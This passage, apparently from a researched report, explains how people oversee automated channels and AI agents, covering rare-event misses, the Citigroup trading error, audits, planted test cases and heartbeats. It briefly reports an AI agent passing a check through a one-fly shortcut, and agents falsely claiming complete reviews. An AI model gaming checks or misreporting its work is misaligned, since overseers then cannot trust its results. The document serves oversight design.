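People may lose less than models do when they pass on what they have learned. Liu cites an earlier experiment in which chains of human players left each other messages about unfamiliar video games and learned about as fast as individuals who kept playing. But Liu's own games changed their layout every round, so a player could not simply pass on a route that had worked, and no one has yet tested people on these games.

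Long chains do occur inside a single agent. An agent that works for days fills its context many times, and each time its software replaces the older part with a summary. The software often writes each new summary from the previous one, the method that lost the most information in Liu's games. The agent's final report may then rest on dozens of retellings, even though the overseer receives it directly from the agent that did the work. Liu recommends storing the full record outside the agent's context and writing each new summary from that record, which uses storage but leaves the context free.

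## The person at the end of an automated channel, and checks that keep it informative

After programs have written, sorted and shortened a report, a person may still have to read it and decide what to do. How well they do this depends partly on what they usually receive through the channel, because frequent false alarms and long quiet stretches both change how people read.

### How people respond to false alarms and rare events

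In laboratory studies, people who are busy with another task tend to answer alarms about as often as the alarms are true, which psychologists call probability matching. In the warehouse example, 900 of the sensor program's 5,850 reports were correct, a precision of 15.4%. A head of security who visited a random 15.4% of the reported doors would make 900 visits and find about 138 of the 900 faults. The head of security should visit every reported door if a visit is worth making at that precision, and none otherwise.

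The evidence on rare problems comes mostly from visual search, in which people look for an object in a cluttered picture. *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) describes a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner that used pictures somewhat like airport X-rays. People missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Wolfe's team suggested that people who keep correctly answering "nothing there" start giving up each search sooner.

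Fleck and Mitroff ran a similar test with 20 young adults, who each looked for a tool among toys, fruit, clothing and birds in 1,400 pictures. Half the participants could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

| Pictures that contained a tool | Tools missed without a correction key | Tools missed with a correction key |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

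Many of the misses were therefore slips by people who had noticed the tool but answered too quickly. If the same happens with reports, a short delay before a closure takes effect would give the reader time to undo it.

Rarity seems to affect even slow, expert work. In *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, a study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, mammogram readers missed 30% of cancers in clinical work, where cancers are rare, and 12% of the same cancers when cancers were common. Fleck and Mitroff had earlier doubted that hasty answers explain radiologists' misses, since a radiologist typically spends 30 to 90 seconds on an image.

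People miss extremely rare targets most often. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a baggage-screening game. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time. They found only 27% of the 30 rarest items, which each appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

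Boredom may be an important reason people miss rare targets. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search 1,420 pictures each, and after a quarter of the pictures asked whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses.

Feedback can make people more likely to miss rare targets, because it mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes a road-hazard experiment in which the effect appeared only when people were told after each answer whether they had been right. Fleck and Mitroff found the effect without giving feedback, so feedback can't be the whole explanation.

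These people were all looking at pictures, while an overseer mostly reads text, so the exact miss rates may not carry over. If overseers also miss more problems when problems are rare, a triage program that raises precision helps its human reader by shortening the list and by making real problems more common in it. But a person who checks the reports that the program closed is searching for rare errors.

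### Citigroup's 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares but entered an order for $444 billion. Two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), later fined the bank about £62 million in total. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) reconstruct what the trader and the monitoring teams saw.

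The trader typed 58 million into the field for units of a share index instead of the field for the order's value. One unit was worth about $7,684. The trader checked the total, but only in a field that multiplies the number of units by the index price. The price feed was down that morning, so the program used −1 as the price and displayed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected to see. Other fields on the same screen displayed the correct value.

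At 8:56 a.m. the order system opened a window with 711 warnings. Of these, 65 were hard blocks, which stop an order, and 646 were soft warnings, which a trader can override. Only 18 warnings were visible at once, so reading them all would have taken 40 screens. The trader could choose "Override soft warnings" or "Cancel all", and chose to override without scrolling down. A soft warning about the order's total value could have exposed the mistake, but the system had no price data, so the warning showed only that the system could not find the total.

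The hard blocks stopped $248 billion of the order. A second window then showed the value of the rest, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

The number of warnings was strong evidence of a mistake. An order for $58 million spread over 349 stocks averages about $166,000 per stock, and the soft limit was $50 million per stock, so a correct order would probably have set off few warnings or none. One line with the count and the largest excess would have conveyed most of this. But the second window showed a single figure, more than 3,000 times the intended amount, and the trader accepted that too, so a better layout might have helped but would not have been a reliable safeguard.

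The people monitoring the trade did no better. The team that normally watched such orders had staff on leave and had handed over at 8:48 to a desk that usually monitored clients' orders. That desk received 284 alerts about very large orders and escalated none of them. While European markets fell, its staff called other trading desks and read the news to find out why. A second team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team emailed the desk at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order, and followed up four hours later when nobody had replied.

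The trader discovered the mistake at 9:07 in a separate system that measures the bank's exposure to the market. It should have shown a positive exposure of $1.075 billion from the client's trade, but it showed a negative exposure of $800 million, which was growing fast. The check was independent because the system tracked the bank's positions and did not rely on the total in the order form. The trader also knew what number to expect. By the time the cancellation went through at 9:10, Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and it lost $48 million.

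Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard limit on the total value of an order since 2013. According to the FCA, the same limit in London would have cancelled the whole order. It would have worked even if nobody had read any warnings, as would a pre-trade limit at Knight Capital.

### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

The trader had to judge one order, but someone who supervises an AI agent may have to judge hundreds of actions a day. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that this work wears down the abilities it requires. Agents produce plans, commands and messages faster than a user can read them, and they ask for permission so often that users start approving without looking. Over time, people who hand over a task get less practice at it and become less able to judge the result. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described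 this in 1983 as an irony of automation: the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails.

Mitchell and colleagues add that a feedback loop could develop. Developers may treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well, and train the next version on it. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, and the next users will check even less. This hypothesis is plausible, but the researchers do not present it as a measured effect.

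Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, observed a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents on ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It was supposed to average the speeds for each fly and then average across all the flies, but it used a single fly to represent the whole group. By chance that fly was close to the average, so the result fell within the permitted margin and passed. The researchers found the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.

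Such a review can take a long time. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents had to find which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart. The answer is just two city names, but the agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read.

Samir Passi co-wrote both works, so they aren't fully independent. The fieldwork shows how a wrong method can pass a check of the result, but it covers only one laboratory, so it can't show how often this happens.

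A sceptic can reply that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines, and that any harm to their skills will be modest and temporary. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent asks for permission to act, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The sceptic's doubt is still reasonable, because much of the evidence for lasting harm comes from users' own accounts and from research on other kinds of automation. The harm should also be compared with the alternative, since engineers without a filter at the gaming platform with 300,000 alerts a day were not reading every alert carefully.

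The search experiments and the Citigroup trade provide stronger evidence that attention fails in the moment. Overseers therefore need checks that still work when the overseers are tired, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend several for that reason.

### Random audits of closed reports

When a program closes a report, no human normally sees it again. An overseer can find out how often the program is wrong by drawing closed reports at random and investigating each one. If a share p of the closures are wrong, a sample of n contains no errors with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one error, the overseer needs

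n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

The right-hand column below assumes that the auditor misses 30% of the errors, about the share of rare targets that people missed in the search experiments.

| Closures that are wrong | Sample needed if the auditor recognises every error | Sample needed if the auditor overlooks 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 42 |
| 5% | 59 | 85 |
| 1% | 299 | 427 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,279 |

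If a perfect auditor finds no errors in 299 closures, the overseer can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% are wrong. The sample needed is nearly the same size whether the program has closed 20,000 reports or two million, so an audit takes a smaller share of the work as volume grows.

The auditor has to look at the system itself, because someone who only rereads the report may repeat the program's mistake. A person, not the program, also has to choose the sample. Even a well-run audit can't find a problem that never produced a report, such as the 100 unlocked doors that the warehouse sensors missed.

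Audits also work badly when real problems are very rare. If a triage program closed every alert in the large security operation where 0.01% of alerts came from real attacks, it would miss every attack, but only one closure in 10,000 would be wrong. An audit of 299 closures would therefore find no errors 97% of the time.

### Planted test cases

An overseer can get around this rarity by planting problems with known answers in the channel. If the triage program misses 5% of attacks, planting 59 attacks gives a 95% chance of exposing at least one miss. An overseer who sampled closed alerts instead would have to check about 600,000 to have the same chance.

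Airports in many countries test their baggage screeners this way. A system called Threat Image Projection adds a picture of a weapon or explosive to the X-ray image of a real bag. Screeners who spot it learn at once that it was a test, and those whose monthly results fall below a standard have to take further training.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether planting test pictures among real ones also helps people find real targets. In the first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among L shapes, and one real picture in ten contained a T. Adding 50 test pictures with feedback helped the students find more of the real Ts without more false alarms. About half of the students saw test pictures that all contained a T, while the others saw a set in which half did. In a later experiment that tracked eye movements,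 students found 76% of the real targets with test pictures and 68% without.

The benefit covered only the kinds of target the researchers had planted. When students had to look for both T and O but every planted case was a T, they got no better at finding O. Eye tracking showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the target they had met most often in the tests, which may explain this result. An overseer who always plants the same fault may therefore train people to look for that fault.

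Other research is less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier experiments in which the only remedy that helped, bursts of common targets with feedback, also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting test cases did not catch more cancers than having two people read each image. A second reader may therefore be the better choice where an organisation can afford one.

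Researchers have used planted cases to test AI agents. In 2026, Smyth and colleagues planted defects in files, and Fu and colleagues introduced faults into working software. Both were research tests, without a human overseer doing a normal job. Mitchell and colleagues propose two checks, which they have not tested: planting errors in agents' output to see whether the overseer notices, and giving agents impossible tasks, such as summarising a deleted file, to see whether they admit failure.

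A planted case has to look real, or a program may handle it differently from ordinary work. It also has to be harmless, so someone must be able to withdraw a fake emergency before others act on it. Employers could use the results to rate staff, and staff who know this may concentrate on spotting tests. Mitchell and colleagues warn of surveillance and distorted incentives when employers monitor overseers' behaviour.

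### Alarms that respond to silence

A monitoring program that has stopped can look the same as one with nothing to report. Engineers solve this by having the program send a short "still running" message, often called a heartbeat, at regular intervals. A second program resets a timer whenever a message arrives and raises an alarm if the timer runs out.

The main choice is how long to wait before raising an alarm. Suppose a program sends a message every minute and the network randomly loses 1% of them. An alarm after one missing message would go off falsely about 14 times a day. An alarm after three missing messages in a row would do so about once in two years, but the overseer would not learn of a real stoppage until about three minutes after the last message.

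A heartbeat may show only that some part of the program is still working. During Amazon's 2025 outage, the account system kept responding but gave wrong answers, and a simple heartbeat could have continued throughout. A heartbeat is more informative if the program can send it only after finishing a real check. The sender could also run a planted fault through the whole channel every hour, which would test the programs in between, and the overseer's screen could raise an alarm if the fault didn't arrive. The timer for this alarm should run on separate equipment, because a power cut that stops both programs would otherwise stop the alarm too.

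### Raw records, independent sensors and labels

An overseer who can open the original records doesn't have to trust a summary. Nobody will read all 7,230 words behind a two-city answer, so it makes sense to pick a few important claims and check each one against the records. A short script can do some of the checks. For example, comparing the files an agent opened with the files in the folder would have exposed many of the false claims of complete review.

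A well-chosen graph can also replace a lot of reading. A researcher in Passi and Singh's laboratory plotted the positions of a fly's left and right front legs, which should alternate as it walks. If they don't, something has gone wrong early in the analysis. But the graph can still look right if the agent's labels are off by one video frame, which can happen because one programming language counts from zero and another from one. Such a quick check catches only errors that visibly change the graph.

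Records can also be incomplete or inaccessible. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, point out that an organisation loses direct control over part of the system once its agents deal with other organisations' agents. Passi and Singh therefore advise organisations that use agents to require access to the records relevant to an incident. An agent's own explanation is a poor substitute, because it can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

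An independent sensor can reveal information that no record contains, as Citigroup's risk system did. It costs money to install and maintain, and it can make the same error as the first sensor, like the camera that also registered a locked door as open.

Labels require much less work. If each message is labeled as written by a program or a person, readers will not mistake length for effort, and auditors can work out separate error rates for each kind of sender. Without labels, readers may discount everything, as employers on Freelancer.com did even with letters that people had written themselves. Like the marks on automatic email, a label doesn't show whether the contents are true, and it works only if senders apply it honestly. A label such as "approved by an employee" should also specify what the employee examined, since approving a draft takes much less effort than investigating the case.

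### A named person with the power to act

Knight Capital's 97 emails went to a group in which nobody had the job of reading them. Naming one person for each kind of escalation fixes that, especially if the system alerts a second person when the first hasn't responded within, say, ten minutes. At Citigroup, such a rule would have alerted a second person to the 9:31 email long before the four-hour follow-up, but too late to stop that morning's trade.

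The person named must also be equipped to do the job. The desk at Citigroup had formally taken over the monitoring eight minutes before the order arrived, but its staff didn't usually do this work. Passi and Singh recommend assigning oversight only to people who are also given the time, training, expertise and authority to intervene. Someone without these is in what they call a "moral crumple zone", where they can be blamed for harm they were poorly placed to prevent. Even a well-prepared person can act only on the information they receive, so this safeguard depends on the other safeguards.

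### Are random samples worth the time?

An overseer with too little time might reasonably spend all of it on the cases that the machine escalates. *Needle problem?* (Ellis, 2026) shows how scarce that time can be. Ellis, who helped build the bug bounty platform Bugcrowd, reports that Microsoft receives around 10,000 vulnerability submissions a month and that 24% of them need no fix. An engineer needs at least an hour to establish that a reported flaw doesn't exist, so these submissions take at least 2,400 hours a month, or the full-time work of about 15 people, before anyone rereads a closed report.

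Random sampling finds far fewer problems than reviewing submissions does in the same time. If every case took an hour, 100 hours spent on submissions like Microsoft's would turn up about 76 things to fix. If 1% of closed reports were wrongly closed, 100 hours spent on a random sample of them would turn up about one.

But escalations measure only the machine's precision. Like Elastic's published figures, they are compatible with both a low and a high miss rate. Finding one wrongly closed report can also expose the cause of many others. Suppose a program closes 10,000 reports a month and 100 of those closures are wrong. An audit of 299 closures will find about three of the wrong ones. If one of the three exposes a faulty rule behind half of the errors, correcting that rule will prevent about 50 wrong closures a month.

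Ellis argues that a real vulnerability should never be lost, because missing one is worse than spending an hour on a false alarm. But the queues Ellis helped build relied on a skilled person reading every plausible report, and there are now too many reports for that. Auditing a small sample of the reports the program closes is a compromise between reading everything and trusting every closure. The overseer can sample more heavily where a miss would do the most harm, but should draw part of the sample from all closures, since the program may be most wrong where nobody suspects a problem.

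The time this takes depends on the work. A security analyst who checks 12 alerts an hour for two hours a week will finish 59 in under three weeks and 299 in about three months. If each case takes an hour, 299 would take an engineer nearly two months of full-time work. A small team may have to settle for 59, which would still probably expose a program that gets one closure in twenty wrong.
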